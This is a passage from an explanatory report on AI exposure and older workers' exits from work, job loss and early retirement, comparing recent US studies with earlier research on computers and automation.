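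Sanzenbacher uses a score from the Digital Planet Initiative at Tufts University. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines three older measures, listed here from the most to the least important:

- The share of a job's tasks on which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could save more than half the time. Human experts and the model GPT-4 both made estimates, and the score uses the average.
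- The share of tasks that suit machine learning, for example because they have well-defined inputs and outputs and need no special dexterity.
- How well AI can imitate the human abilities that a job requires. People in an online survey rated 52 abilities, from speech recognition (which AI does well) to explosive strength (which it doesn't).

Web and digital interface designers score 100 for AI exposure and computer programmers 97.1, while painters score 5 and roof bolters in mines 0. Workers near retirement have about the same average exposure as those in mid-career.

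Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, which they revised in November 2026, build a more detailed score. They split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into about 99,000 smaller ones. Preparing a tax return, for instance, becomes gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, and so on. Three AI models then estimate the percentage of the time that AI could save (A), the percentage of the work it could complete alone to a professional standard (B), and the percentage on which people keep an advantage, such as work that needs physical presence or legal authority (C). The task's score is

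(A + B + 100 − C) ÷ 3.

A task with A at 60, B at 30 and C at 40 would score 50. The average occupation scored 12 for the technology that preceded ChatGPT and 45 for the AI agents of 2026, so a fixed score can soon be out of date.

These scores measure what AI could do, not what employers use it for, but the two are related. Across 141 occupations, Dominski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match) between the rise in their score and the share of workers who said they used generative AI at work. Their score for the older machine-learning technology was not correlated with generative AI use. Since the Digital Planet score includes suitability for machine learning, part of it may be irrelevant to generative AI, which would tend to make Sanzenbacher's estimates too small.

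### Two interviews, one year apart

Sanzenbacher uses CPS data on people aged 55 and over who had a job at their household's fourth interview. He checks whether they were still working at the last interview, a year later.

| First of the two interviews | Second interview | Use in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2014 – February 2019 | January 2015 – February 2020 | Before ChatGPT |
| March 2019 – December 2020 | March 2020 – December 2021 | Left out because of the pandemic |
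| January – November 2021 | January – November 2022 | Before ChatGPT |
| December 2021 – November 2022 | December 2022 – November 2023 | Left out because the launch fell within the year |
| December 2022 – April 2025 | December 2023 – April 2026 | After ChatGPT |

About 85% of the months in the "before" period are from early 2019 or earlier. The study therefore mostly compares the second half of the 2010s with 2023–2026, and many things besides AI changed for office workers between those periods.

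More exposed and less exposed workers have always differed, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Over the whole period, 11.7% of workers with above-median exposure stopped working within a year, compared with 14.1% of the others. The more exposed group is also better educated (50.6% have a bachelor's degree, compared with 27.3%) and less likely to work part time. Office work is less physically demanding than jobs such as house painting, so office workers tend to have longer careers.

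To allow for this, Sanzenbacher uses a probit regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't:

probability of leaving = Φ(a + b × exposure + c × exposure after launch + controls).

Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. "Exposure after launch" is the worker's exposure score if the first interview was after ChatGPT's launch, and zero otherwise. The term b measures the difference between more and less exposed jobs before the launch, and c measures how that difference changed afterward. The controls include education, race, marital status and pay.

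He runs the regression for four outcomes: any exit from work, unemployment, leaving the labour force, and saying that one has retired (a subset of leaving the labour force). The main outcome is any exit, but the brief labels its equation "Probability of retiring", which may have added to the confusion about what he found.

### What changed after the launch

The brief reports results for an 18-point difference in exposure, which is one standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores vary among workers).

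| Status a year later | Difference before the launch | Change after the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not working, for any reason | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Out of the labour force | −0.54 | +0.28 (not significant) |
| Retired, by their own account | +0.11 | +0.02 |

*Percentage points for each additional 18 points of exposure, at the average score of 54.*

Before the launch, a worker with a score of 72 was 0.55 points less likely to stop working within a year than a similar worker with a score of 54. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.05 points, so the advantage of being in a more exposed job had nearly disappeared. Among 1,000 workers with the higher score, about five more stopped working each year than the old pattern would predict. Roughly half of them were looking for another job. (The parts don't add up exactly to the total because the probit formula isn't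 linear.)

Most of the others did not call themselves retired either. While 0.28 points more left the labour force, only 0.02 points more said they had retired. The remaining 0.26 points are people who were neither working nor looking for work, but did not say they had retired. They might be ill, caring for a relative or, like Ruth after she stopped sending out applications, too discouraged to keep looking. Some may call themselves retired in a later year, too late for the 12-month interview to record.

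### Programmers and painters

To show what these numbers mean for particular jobs, Sanzenbacher calculates how likely older workers in six occupations would be to stop working within a year:

| Occupation | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | about 1.5% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% | 4% |
| Maintenance and repair | 12.3% | 13.4% | 9% |
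| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% | 16% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 22% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 28% |

For programmers, this means 11 in 100 would stop working each year instead of 9. If nobody returned to work and the rates stayed the same, about 56 of every 100 older programmers would still be working after five years, instead of 63.

These figures are predictions from the regression, and Sanzenbacher didn't count how many programmers left. A programmer's score of 97.1 is about 5.4 standard deviations above zero, and 5.4 times the estimated 0.50 points is 2.7 points, close to the 2.4 in the table. A painter's score of 5 gives 0.14 points. The model assumes that AI's effect is proportional to a job's score, with no effect at zero. If older programmers had fared much better or worse than other highly exposed workers, the 28% would barely reflect it.

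Programmers still leave work less often than painters after the increase. The finding that the advantage of exposed jobs had nearly disappeared comes from comparing people with similar education and pay, whereas the typical programmer has more education and higher pay than the typical painter.

The predictions are less reliable for estimating the total number of people affected. In jobs with middling exposure, the predicted increase is between 1.1 and 1.7 points. If the increase averaged 1.4 points among the roughly 37 million Americans aged 55 and over who have jobs, AI would put about 500,000 more of them out of work a year later, and around half of those would be looking for a job. But only about a million people in this age group were unemployed in September 2026, and it is hard to believe that AI accounts for a quarter of them. Comparing occupations can show that some fared worse than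 others, which isn't enough to establish how they would all have fared without AI.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

The estimates for unemployment and for leaving the labour force are both 0.28 points, but only the unemployment estimate is statistically significant. The estimate for leaving the labour force is less precise because many more older workers leave the labour force each year than become unemployed, which makes the number leaving vary more by chance. For example, if 11 in 100 leave the labour force and two in 100 become unemployed, random variation is more than twice as large for the number leaving.

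In the brief, an estimate counts as significant if its 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero. The interval for leaving the labour force includes zero. Such intervals normally extend equally far on both sides of the estimate, so this one must also include 0.56, which is twice the estimate. The data are therefore compatible with no increase in people leaving the labour force, and also with an increase twice as large as the one in unemployment.

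The same caution applies to the retirement estimate. If it is about as imprecise, its interval runs from roughly −0.26 to +0.30 points. The average scores of the more and less exposed halves of the workforce probably differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. At the top of the interval, AI would therefore cause about one additional retirement a year for every 200 workers in the more exposed half, compared with the less exposed half. That is about as large as the effect could be without showing up in the national participation rate. So Sanzenbacher's results make a large increase in AI-related retirements unlikely, but both his study and the national statistics could have missed a small one.

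A statistically significant result can also occur by chance. If AI had no effect, an estimate would still be significant at the 10% level one time in ten. With four independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is about 34%. The brief's four outcomes overlap, so the real chance is probably lower, and its estimates may be significant at stricter levels. The increase in unemployment is more convincing if it also appears in other studies.

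### How news reports and the author described the results

InvestmentNews' *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* (2026) correctly reports that the increase was mainly in moves to unemployment, but its headline mentions only retirement, the one outcome that hardly changed.

The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early* is closer to the results because it stresses that people ended up unemployed rather than retired. However, it omits the less certain increase in people who had stopped looking for work. It also reports that exposed workers are more than twice as likely as others to have a degree, but they are 1.9 times as likely according to the brief's figures.

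According to TheStreet's *Workers over 55 in AI-exposed jobs face new reality*, the exits look far more like "involuntary displacement" than voluntary retirement. That may well be right, but the unemployed also include people who quit and then look for work. Researchers could check this with the CPS, which separates job losers from job leavers, but the brief doesn't report the split.

Sanzenbacher gave AARP a different explanation. He said people "just get out of town" because they don't want to learn a new technology, and compared this to what happened with personal computers. His study can't confirm this, because the CPS has no questions about why people avoid or accept AI. If many people were retiring for this reason, the retirement estimate should also have been higher than 0.02 points.

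His remark could be consistent with his results, because the brief's definition of avoidance includes people who quit to look for a job that AI won't affect, and they would count as unemployed. But leaving a well-paid job at 58 before finding another is risky, so layoffs seem a more likely source of most of the increase.

AARP also wrote that older programmers were up to 25% more likely to "leave the workforce". But that figure includes people still looking for a job, so the increase in programmers who left the labour force would be smaller.

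### What else could explain the increase

The technology industry began to shrink in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. Four of the five occupations with the highest Digital Planet scores are web developers, database architects, computer programmers and data scientists, so a slump in technology companies could easily look like an effect of AI. The brief doesn't report results without these occupations. In their own study, Dominski and colleagues dropped all computer and mathematical occupations, and their estimates barely changed. This is indirect evidence that the slump isn't the main explanation for Sanzenbacher's results either.

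A wider slowdown in office hiring is harder to rule out. Sanzenbacher controls for education, which accounts for graduates always having had longer careers. But in the regression as he describes it, only the effect of exposure can change after the launch. If graduates in general had more trouble keeping jobs after 2022, the estimated effect of AI would include some of that, because graduates tend to work in exposed jobs. He could test this by letting the effect of education change after the launch too.

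Sanzenbacher mentions cuts to federal research funding under the Trump administration, which may have hit exposed jobs especially hard. The cuts can explain only part of the result, because for a little under half of the months in the "after" period, the second interview took place in December 2024 or earlier, before that administration took office. Repeating the analysis on those months alone would remove the problem, but the smaller sample would make the estimates less precise.

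Other changes could have hidden some of AI's effect on exits from exposed jobs. Sanzenbacher suggests that the boom in AI start-ups has increased demand for workers such as data scientists, perhaps only temporarily. The spread of remote work since 2020 could also have helped older office workers stay in their jobs longer.

Errors in matching occupations probably make the estimates too small as well. The CPS uses broader occupation codes than the exposure data, so loan officers and credit counsellors, for example, share one code and get an average score. This blurs the difference between more and less exposed workers. The problem is probably minor, because when Dominski and colleagues switched to more detailed codes, their main estimate for young workers changed only from −8.2% to −7.3%.

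The most useful additional check would be a placebo test in which Sanzenbacher pretends that ChatGPT came out in late 2016 and runs the same regression on the years around that date. If exits from exposed jobs also rose then, something other than generative AI was probably raising them. Dominski and colleagues ran this kind of test for employment and unemployment across all workers and found no significant change before generative AI.

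### Older workers in payroll records

Payroll records cover far more people than the CPS. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Their main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month, up to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare how employment in each has changed since November 2022.

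Employment in the group most exposed to AI fell relative to the least exposed group by about 18% among workers aged 22–25, but by only 0.9% among workers aged 50 and over. The estimate for older workers comes from firms present in the data since 2018, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a relative fall of about 6.6% to a relative rise of 4.8%. In a second sample of firms present since 2021, the gap for older workers was 1.7%. It grew to 4.7% after the researchers allowed for education, remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, but that wasn't statistically significant either.

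The payroll data show no sign of a mass departure of older workers from AI-exposed jobs, but they fit a moderate decline about as well as no decline.

The study also includes mixed evidence on whether AI is helping older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data on conversations with the chatbot Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Among workers over 50, employment grew about 1.5% more for each standard deviation increase in working with AI, while handing tasks over made no significant difference. This is consistent with AI extending some careers. But in one of the two sets of usage data, greater overall use of Claude in an occupation was associated with significantly lower employment growth for this age group.

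Since 2022, the share of workers who leave their employer has fallen in every age group, in both the most and the least exposed jobs. This seems to contradict Sanzenbacher's finding, but the share includes people who move to another job, and fewer people do that when hiring is slow. Suppose that 20 in 100 workers used to leave their employer each year, 12 for another job and eight to stop working or look for work. If eight now leave for another job and nine leave without one, total departures have fallen to 17 even though more people end up without a job.

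Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell these groups apart, because ADP's records don't show where people go after they leave. But they cite early evidence from California unemployment insurance claims that layoffs have risen among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. That would fit Sanzenbacher's results, since half of his more exposed group has a degree.

### A second study using the CPS

Dominski and colleagues use the CPS to follow occupations instead of individuals. In their main analysis, they compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 and ask whether outcomes differed in occupations where exposure had risen more. In a second analysis, they track each occupation quarter by quarter as chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents came into use. For workers aged 50–64, the two methods give different answers:

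| Workers aged 50–64 | Main analysis | Quarter-by-quarter analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number employed | −0.8% | −2.9% |
| Unemployment rate | +0.21 points | +0.49 points (significant) |
| Weekly hours | −0.04 | −0.36 (significant) |

*Change for each standard deviation of exposure.*

The increase in unemployment is in the same direction as Sanzenbacher's finding, but it is clear only in the second analysis. The main analysis also shows unemployment among graduates rising by about half a percentage point, with similar increases in each age group. Both studies use CPS data from much the same years, so a chance fluctuation in the survey could affect both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a separate source, such as unemployment insurance records, would be.

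The two studies also measure different things. The unemployment rate can rise because more people lose their jobs or because those who lost them take longer to find new ones. Dominski and colleagues' older group ends at 64, so their results don't cover people who left at 65 or later.

### Evidence from Sweden and Finland

Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, use monthly records of everyone employed in Sweden to compare more and less exposed occupations at the same employer. By early 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones, had risen by 1.3% among people over 50 and fallen by 5.5% among those aged 22–25.

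The same may not be true in the United States, for two reasons. Swedish employment law encourages employers to dismiss their newest staff first, which protects older workers whatever the cause of the cuts. Employment in more and less exposed jobs was also moving differently before ChatGPT, by amounts comparable to the average change afterwards.

Lodefalk and colleagues also show how easily researchers could mistake the effects of other causes for those of AI. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's launch. Job advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise, and by a further 6% after the launch, though the second drop wasn't statistically significant. US interest rates also began to rise in early 2022, and Sanzenbacher's study can't similarly separate their effects from those of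 AI.

The benefits available also affect whether older people who lose their jobs become unemployed or retire. *Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement*, a study of earlier digital technology in Finland, finds that tightening access to extended unemployment benefits would raise employment mostly among the older workers whose jobs were more exposed to that technology. The same technology could therefore lead to a different mix of unemployment and retirement in a country with different benefit rules.

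### How employment can stay stable while more people leave

Sanzenbacher counts people who leave work, while the payroll studies count how many are employed, which also depends on how many people join the group. Suppose an occupation employs 10,000 people aged 55 and over. Each year 1,000 of them stop working and 1,000 others replace them, mostly colleagues who turn 55. If AI raises the number who stop working to 1,050, and employers hire 50 additional people in that age group, perhaps instead of new graduates, the payroll count stays at 10,000 despite the 50 extra departures.

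Dominski and colleagues found that the number of graduates aged 30–49 working in exposed occupations grew, but unemployment among graduates from those occupations also rose. They interpret this as more turnover, with some people losing jobs as others gain them.

Even if no one replaced the older workers who left, the payroll data might not show the losses. If Sanzenbacher's estimate is right, the annual exit rate from the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 1.4 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Between November 2022 and June 2026, that would reduce older workers' employment in the most exposed jobs by about 5% at most, and by less if some of them found new work. A 5% decline is within the range of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate for workers over 50.

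## Evidence from computers and earlier automation

Researchers have had less than four years to see how generative AI affects older workers. Computers and other automation spread over several decades, so economists have had time to see who left work and how long the effect lasted. Some older workers stopped working sooner when technology changed their jobs, but others worked longer.

### Steady change and sudden change

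In 1993, the economists Ann Bartel and Nachum Sicherman published one of the first tests. They followed older American men through surveys from 1966 to 1983 and used productivity growth in each man's industry as a stand-in for technological change. An earlier version, *Technological Change and the Careers of Older Workers* (1990), covers 35 industrial sectors.

The effect depended on whether workers could anticipate the change. In a later summary, *Technological Change and the Labor Market*, Bartel and Sicherman (1999) report that men retired later in industries where technology advanced quickly on average. But when the pace rose unexpectedly, men retired earlier, especially those aged 65 and over.

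Their explanation is that workers in a constantly changing industry keep getting trained, so a 62-year-old there has only the latest change to catch up on. When an industry changes after using the same methods for 20 years, a worker of the same age has far more to learn and just as little time to benefit. Hægeland, Rønningen and Salvanes (2007) make a similar argument in *Adapt or withdraw?*, using Norwegian data that link workers to their employers. They found that early retirement became more likely when a firm invested in new equipment or introduced new process technology.

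Productivity growth is a crude measure of technological change, because recessions and energy prices affect it too. It is also the same for an accountant and a machine operator in the same industry. In addition, the men in Bartel and Sicherman's sample were surveyed before most offices had personal computers. The results are therefore better evidence for the general principle than for the size of any effect on office workers.

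### Did using a computer delay retirement?

The economist Leora Friedberg studied individual computer users in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* (2003), taking her retirement data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50. In an earlier version of the paper, from 1999, she reported that people in the survey who didn't use a computer were 25% more likely to leave work between 1992 and 1996 than those who did.

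That gap could have arisen even if computers had no effect on retirement, because people who are about to retire have little reason to learn to use a computer. Friedberg found signs of this in the CPS, where computer use was roughly the same at most ages and fell only among the oldest workers. She concluded that older workers used computers less mainly because they were close to retiring, not because of age alone.

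To get around the problem, Friedberg used an instrumental variable, something that affects computer use but shouldn't affect retirement in any other way. She chose the average computer use of prime-age workers in the same type of job. Suppose that 80% of prime-age insurance clerks use a computer, compared with 20% of prime-age shop assistants. A 58-year-old clerk is more likely to use one than a 58-year-old shop assistant, whatever either plans to do at 62. If older clerks also retire later than similar shop assistants, their retirement plans can't be the reason they learned to use computers.

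Computers may not be the reason for the later retirements, because jobs with many computers could differ in other ways that delay retirement, such as being more comfortable. Friedberg controlled for many characteristics of the workers and their jobs, but no survey measures all of them.

Friedberg's estimates also changed between versions. In an early one, she estimated that using a computer lowered the probability of retiring by 30%. In the 1999 version, she called the results inconclusive, though they pointed the same way, especially for people aged 55–59. In the 2001 version, she used this method again and concluded that computer use delays retirement. I trust the direction of the effect more than the 30% estimate.

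The same method could work for AI. Researchers could predict whether a 60-year-old uses AI from how many people in their thirties and forties use it in the same kind of job, and then see when the 60-year-old retires.

### Workers who fell behind, 1984–2017

The most detailed study of computers and retirement is *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, by Hudomiet and Willis (2021). They measure a "knowledge gap", meaning how much less likely older workers were to use computers than younger workers in the same kind of job. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021), gives an example. If 70% of secretaries in their forties used word processors in 1992, but only 60% of those over 50 did, the gap was 10 percentage points.

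In the underlying model, the gap is

probability that a computer is useful in the job × probability that the worker can't use one where it is useful.

Hudomiet and Willis assume that everyone under 50 learns to use a computer if their job calls for it. In the example, this means computers are useful to 70% of secretaries. One in seven of the older secretaries who need a computer can't use one, which is 10% of all older secretaries (0.7 × 1/7). If some secretaries in their forties were struggling too, the 10% still measures how much further behind the older ones were.

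The study links more than seven million pairs of CPS interviews held a year apart. It tests whether workers aged 50–69 left more often in years when the gap in their occupation was unusually large. A second test also compares these workers with younger people in the same occupation and year. It is more reliable because a slump affecting everyone in the occupation can't produce the result.

| Outcome for workers aged 50–69 | Effect of a 10-point knowledge gap |
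| --- | --- |
| Leaving the labour force within a year | 1 to 1.4 points higher, compared with an average of 8% |
| Becoming unemployed within a year | About zero |
| Annual earnings | 6–7% lower |
| Annual earnings of people who worked all year | About 2.5% lower in the more reliable comparison |

The extra point or so is an average across all older workers in these occupations, most of whom could use a computer, so the effect on those who couldn't may be larger. Out of 1,000 older workers in an occupation with a 10-point gap, about 100 would lack the skills. Normally 80 of the 1,000 would leave the labour force in a year, and the gap would add 10 to 14. If all the additional leavers came from the 100 who lacked the skills, the exit rate in that group would rise from 8% to around 20%. Hudomiet and Willis compare groups of workers, so they can't confirm that the additional leavers were the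 ones who lacked the skills.

The effects were larger for women, office workers, people with some college education and people aged 60–64. The data don't show whether these people left to avoid computers. Managers began typing their own letters, so one secretary could serve more of them. A 62-year-old secretary who lost her job this way might have retired without looking for another, and the CPS would have recorded the same move if she had retired to avoid learning word processing. The fall in earnings suggests that employers valued these workers less.

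In the Health and Retirement Study, workers aged 55–59 in groups with a larger gap expected to retire earlier, and fewer of them were working full time at 65. However, Hudomiet and Willis found no significant effect on job satisfaction or mental health. If dislike of computers had been the main reason for leaving, I would expect these workers to have been less satisfied with their jobs, although this sample is much smaller than the CPS sample.

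By the mid-2010s, the gap had closed in most occupations. Computer programmers never had one, since all of them used computers from the start. Older property managers, some sales staff and factory foremen still lagged in the early 2010s. The gap closed partly because some older workers learned to use computers, and partly because others retired and the people who turned 50 after them had already used computers for years.

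### Automation at Dutch firms

Unlike an office computer, which usually needs someone to operate it, a self-service checkout can replace a cashier. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) studies how employees fared when Dutch firms bought automation between 2000 and 2016.

Dutch firms record payments to outside automation specialists as a separate cost. Bessen and colleagues looked for years in which this cost, as a share of the firm's other costs, was at least three times its usual level. Of the 35,567 firms in the data, 10,422 had at least one such year. They followed people who had worked at one of these firms for at least three years and compared them with workers on similar pay, in the same sector, whose employers automated at another time.

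Four years after the spike, 12.5% of the remaining long-serving staff were leaving their employer each year, versus 8.8% in the comparison group. Over five years, the average worker lost about 10% of one year's earnings, mainly through time without a job. The journal version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), puts the loss at 9%. Benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings, and older workers lost more than younger ones.

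The share of long-serving workers in early retirement was 0.3 percentage points higher than the 1.7% in the comparison group, a relative increase of 18%. That is three more early retirees per 1,000 workers, but the 1,000 include people in their thirties, who can't draw a retirement pension. If only 200 of the 1,000 were old enough to retire early, the increase among those 200 would be about 1.5 percentage points.

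Dutch rules affect this number. Bessen and colleagues count people as retired early if they receive retirement benefits before the legal age, so a worker without access to such benefits isn't counted. For most of the period, people who lost a job could also draw unemployment benefits for up to 38 months. A 62-year-old could have spent the last years before a pension on those benefits without being counted as an early retiree.

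By contrast, workers had no such losses when their firms spent heavily on computers. One reason may be that many Dutch office workers had probably used computers for years by 2000, so new machines would have required less learning than the first ones did.

Industrial robots may have had a similar effect to the automation in the Dutch study. The economist Ludger Woessmann and co-authors found that exposure to robots increased early retirement among manufacturing workers. It also increased training, particularly in service jobs that robots affected only indirectly.

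### How benefits changed the outcome in Finland

*Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement*, the Finnish study of earlier digital technology, measures how much benefit rules can add to the effect of automation. Finland let older people who lost a job stay on unemployment benefits until they could draw a pension, which is known there as the "unemployment tunnel". Workers could enter it at 57 from 2007 to 2011. The government then raised the age to 58 in 2012 and to 59 in 2015, so researchers could compare people of the same age with and without access.

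| Yearly chance of leaving work at 57–58 | Average automation risk | Higher automation risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access to the tunnel | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Access to the tunnel | 6.9% | 9.1% |

*Calculated from the study's main estimates. "Higher" means one standard deviation above average.*

Automation risk alone raised the chance of leaving by 1.1 percentage points, and access to the tunnel alone raised it by 1.8. Together they raised it by 4 points, or about 80%, more than the sum of their separate effects. The tunnel gave workers a reason to accept a layoff and employers a reason to choose older staff when they cut jobs.

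Many of these people were in effect retiring, but most went onto unemployment or disability benefits, and few moved straight into inactivity. A rise in unemployment among older workers in Finland can therefore reflect early retirement. That is less likely in the United States, where most states pay unemployment benefits for at most about six months.

### Why some people left and others stayed

The studies covered workers with different levels of computer skill, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Friedberg's computer users had already learned the technology, and they stayed longer. Hudomiet and Willis found more departures in groups where many people hadn't learned it. Both could happen in the same office, where one bookkeeper learns the new spreadsheet software and stays while another retires. The Finnish results fit this explanation, because older workers in occupations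 that rely heavily on computer skills were less likely to leave.

Training can help workers adapt to new technology and stay in work longer, if it comes early enough to be worth the effort. Messe and colleagues (2014), cited in the Finnish study, found that technological change kept people working longer in jobs that offered frequent training. This fits Bartel and Sicherman's explanation.

The same review, however, cites Burlon and Vilalta-Bufí (2016), who found that large technological changes can delay retirement, because the increase in productivity and pay outweighs the loss of old skills. Workers get that benefit only if they stay employed and can use the new technology.

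Whether workers retire when technology changes also depends on whether they can afford to. Bartel and Sicherman found the strongest response to sudden change among men aged 65 and over, most of whom could draw a pension. Hudomiet and Willis found the strongest response at ages 60–64, and suggest that people still working after 65 are unusual because they have already chosen to stay. The same new machine could therefore lead to very different numbers of retirements in two age groups at the same firm.

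### What the computer record predicts for AI

Like the office computer, AI mostly affects office work, takes time to learn, and is less common among older workers. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, chatbot use at work is flat for most of a career and then drops, as computer use did.

A rough calculation can be made by assuming that falling behind on AI is as damaging as falling behind on computers. In the figures AARP reported, AI use at work is about 12 percentage points lower at ages 50–64 than at 30–49. If that difference is treated as a knowledge gap, Hudomiet and Willis's estimates imply that an extra 1.2 to 1.7 in every 100 older workers would leave the labour force each year. With roughly 37 million people aged 55 and over in work, that would be 440,000 to 620,000 people a year. But the national participation rate is consistent with a total loss of at most about 400,000 since late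 2022.

The 12-point difference overstates the gap because older and younger people do different jobs, whereas Hudomiet and Willis compare people within the same occupation. Even half that gap would remove more than 400,000 people from the workforce in two years, which is about the most that is consistent with the national data. So far, not using AI has probably ended fewer careers than not using a computer did in the late 1980s. That makes sense if many employers still treat AI as optional, since a secretary in 1992 whose office had replaced its typewriters had to use a computer.

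What people do after leaving also differs between the Center for Retirement Research study of AI and Hudomiet and Willis. The two studies measure technology differently, but they track the people who leave in the same way, so these outcomes can be compared.

| Change in yearly moves out of work | Computers (10-point knowledge gap) | AI (18 more points of exposure) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To unemployment | About zero | +0.28 points |
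| Out of the labour force | +1 to +1.4 points | +0.28 points (not significant) |

Computers moved older people out of the labour force without increasing unemployment. If older workers were mostly leaving to avoid AI, I would expect the AI column to be closer to that pattern.

The comparison is limited because an exposure score doesn't show whether older workers have fallen behind in using AI. Programmers had no knowledge gap with computers, yet they are among the workers most exposed to AI. A closer test would compare AI use among people in their forties and those over 50 in each occupation, then check whether older workers are more likely to retire in occupations where the gap is larger.

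### Where AI differs from the computer

AI is spreading much faster than computers did. In the 1980s, between 20% and 50% of college graduates used a computer at work, depending on their age, and the gap between older and younger workers didn't close until the mid-2010s. Chatbots reached over 40% of workers under 50 in little more than three years. Bartel and Sicherman's results suggest that such a sudden change should cause more early retirement, because fewer workers can finish their careers before it arrives.

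But fast adoption could shorten the difficult period. In Pew's surveys, workers aged 50–64 were only about a year behind those aged 30–49. If that lag doesn't grow, few people will spend long at a disadvantage. The early figures on AI use support this, but no study cited here separates the effect of adoption speed from AI's other effects. Researchers could compare employers that introduced AI abruptly with those that phased it in, much as Bessen and colleagues used the timing of automation spending.

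People can also operate AI in ordinary language, which should make it easier to learn and so lead fewer people to retire early. Hudomiet and Willis point out that many men born in the 1930s had to learn to type before they could make much use of a computer. Someone who is 60 today was a teenager when the IBM PC came out, and has probably used computers for most of their career. Self-reported retirement has barely risen in jobs exposed to AI, which gives the expectation about retirement some indirect support. But older workers still use AI less than younger workers do, despite its ease of use.

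Using AI well also requires noticing when its answers are wrong, which may favour experienced staff. Hailey D'Elia, a researcher at the Urban Institute, a think tank, told AARP that young people take AI's answers back to older colleagues who know the subject. Employers might therefore want to keep those colleagues longer, although D'Elia's observation doesn't establish how many employers do.

The difference that worries me most is that AI can do whole tasks. A word processor helped a secretary type a letter, but an AI agent can draft the letter, look up the figures and send it. AI's effects should therefore resemble those of automation at Dutch firms, where workers lost jobs and earnings, more than those of computer purchases, which caused no such losses. More of the affected older workers would then be laid off, and fewer would leave because they didn't want to learn the technology.

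The rise in unemployment among older workers in exposed jobs fits that expectation, but a slump in office hiring could also explain it. The Dutch study also found that displacement built up over several years after a firm automated. If AI displaces workers as gradually, the first few years of data will understate how many older workers eventually lose their jobs. To find out, researchers would need to know when each employer began handing whole tasks to AI, and then follow its older staff for at least five years.

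## What follows job loss or early retirement

Workers laid off after 55 often retire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. Their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished the position. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25–54 were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55–64 and 38.6% of those aged 65 and over.

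### From layoff to retirement

The previous edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024), also shows what the others were doing:

| Age | Working again | Looking for work | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–54 | 74.5% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 55–64 | 55.3% | 16.1% | 28.6% |
| 65 and over | 34.4% | 13.1% | 52.5% |

*Status in January 2024 of people who lost a long-held job in 2021–2023.*

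The share still looking for work is about the same at 60 as at 40. The two ages differ in the last column, which includes people like Ruth, who stopped applying and later called herself retired. So unemployment figures miss much of the damage that layoffs do to older workers.

Some older workers who were not working after a layoff would have stopped anyway. In the Center for Retirement Research's sample, roughly 13% of workers aged 55 and over stopped working within a year. At that rate, about 19% would stop within 18 months, the average time since the layoff if job losses were spread evenly. About half of those who had lost a job were not working. Because that share is much higher than 19%, layoffs seem to account for most of these cases.

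AI didn't create the age gap in reemployment. In January 2004, 56% of displaced workers aged 55–64 and 24% of those aged 65 and over had found work again, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reemployment of displaced workers by age, January 2004* (2004). In the 22 years since, the rate has hardly changed for the younger group and has risen for the older one.

The number of people losing jobs rose by 746,000 between the last two surveys. About 500,000 of that increase came from people who said their employer had abolished their position or shift. A worker replaced by software would probably give that answer, but workers who lose their jobs in an ordinary reorganisation give it too, and the survey doesn't ask about technology.

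People whose positions disappear also have more trouble finding work. In January 2024, 57.9% of them had a job again, compared with 70.3% of those whose workplace had closed or moved. One possible reason is that employers may see a person cut from a surviving team as someone the company could spare, which they can't infer when a whole office closes.

Many of those who find work earn less. In January 2026, 49% of people who had gone from one full-time job to another were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. More than a quarter had taken a pay cut of at least 20%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's published tables don't break these pay changes down by age. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that older workers were likely to earn considerably less in a new job, and that this made them less motivated to look for one.

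The two hypothetical editors from the section on economic theory both earn $73,320, but one would retire if her pay fell below $50,000 and the other if his fell below $70,000. If both lose their jobs and the best offer either gets pays 20% less, or $58,656, she accepts it and he retires. He would have kept working at his old salary, so the layoff caused his retirement, even though he turned down a job.

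### Do employers turn older applicants away?

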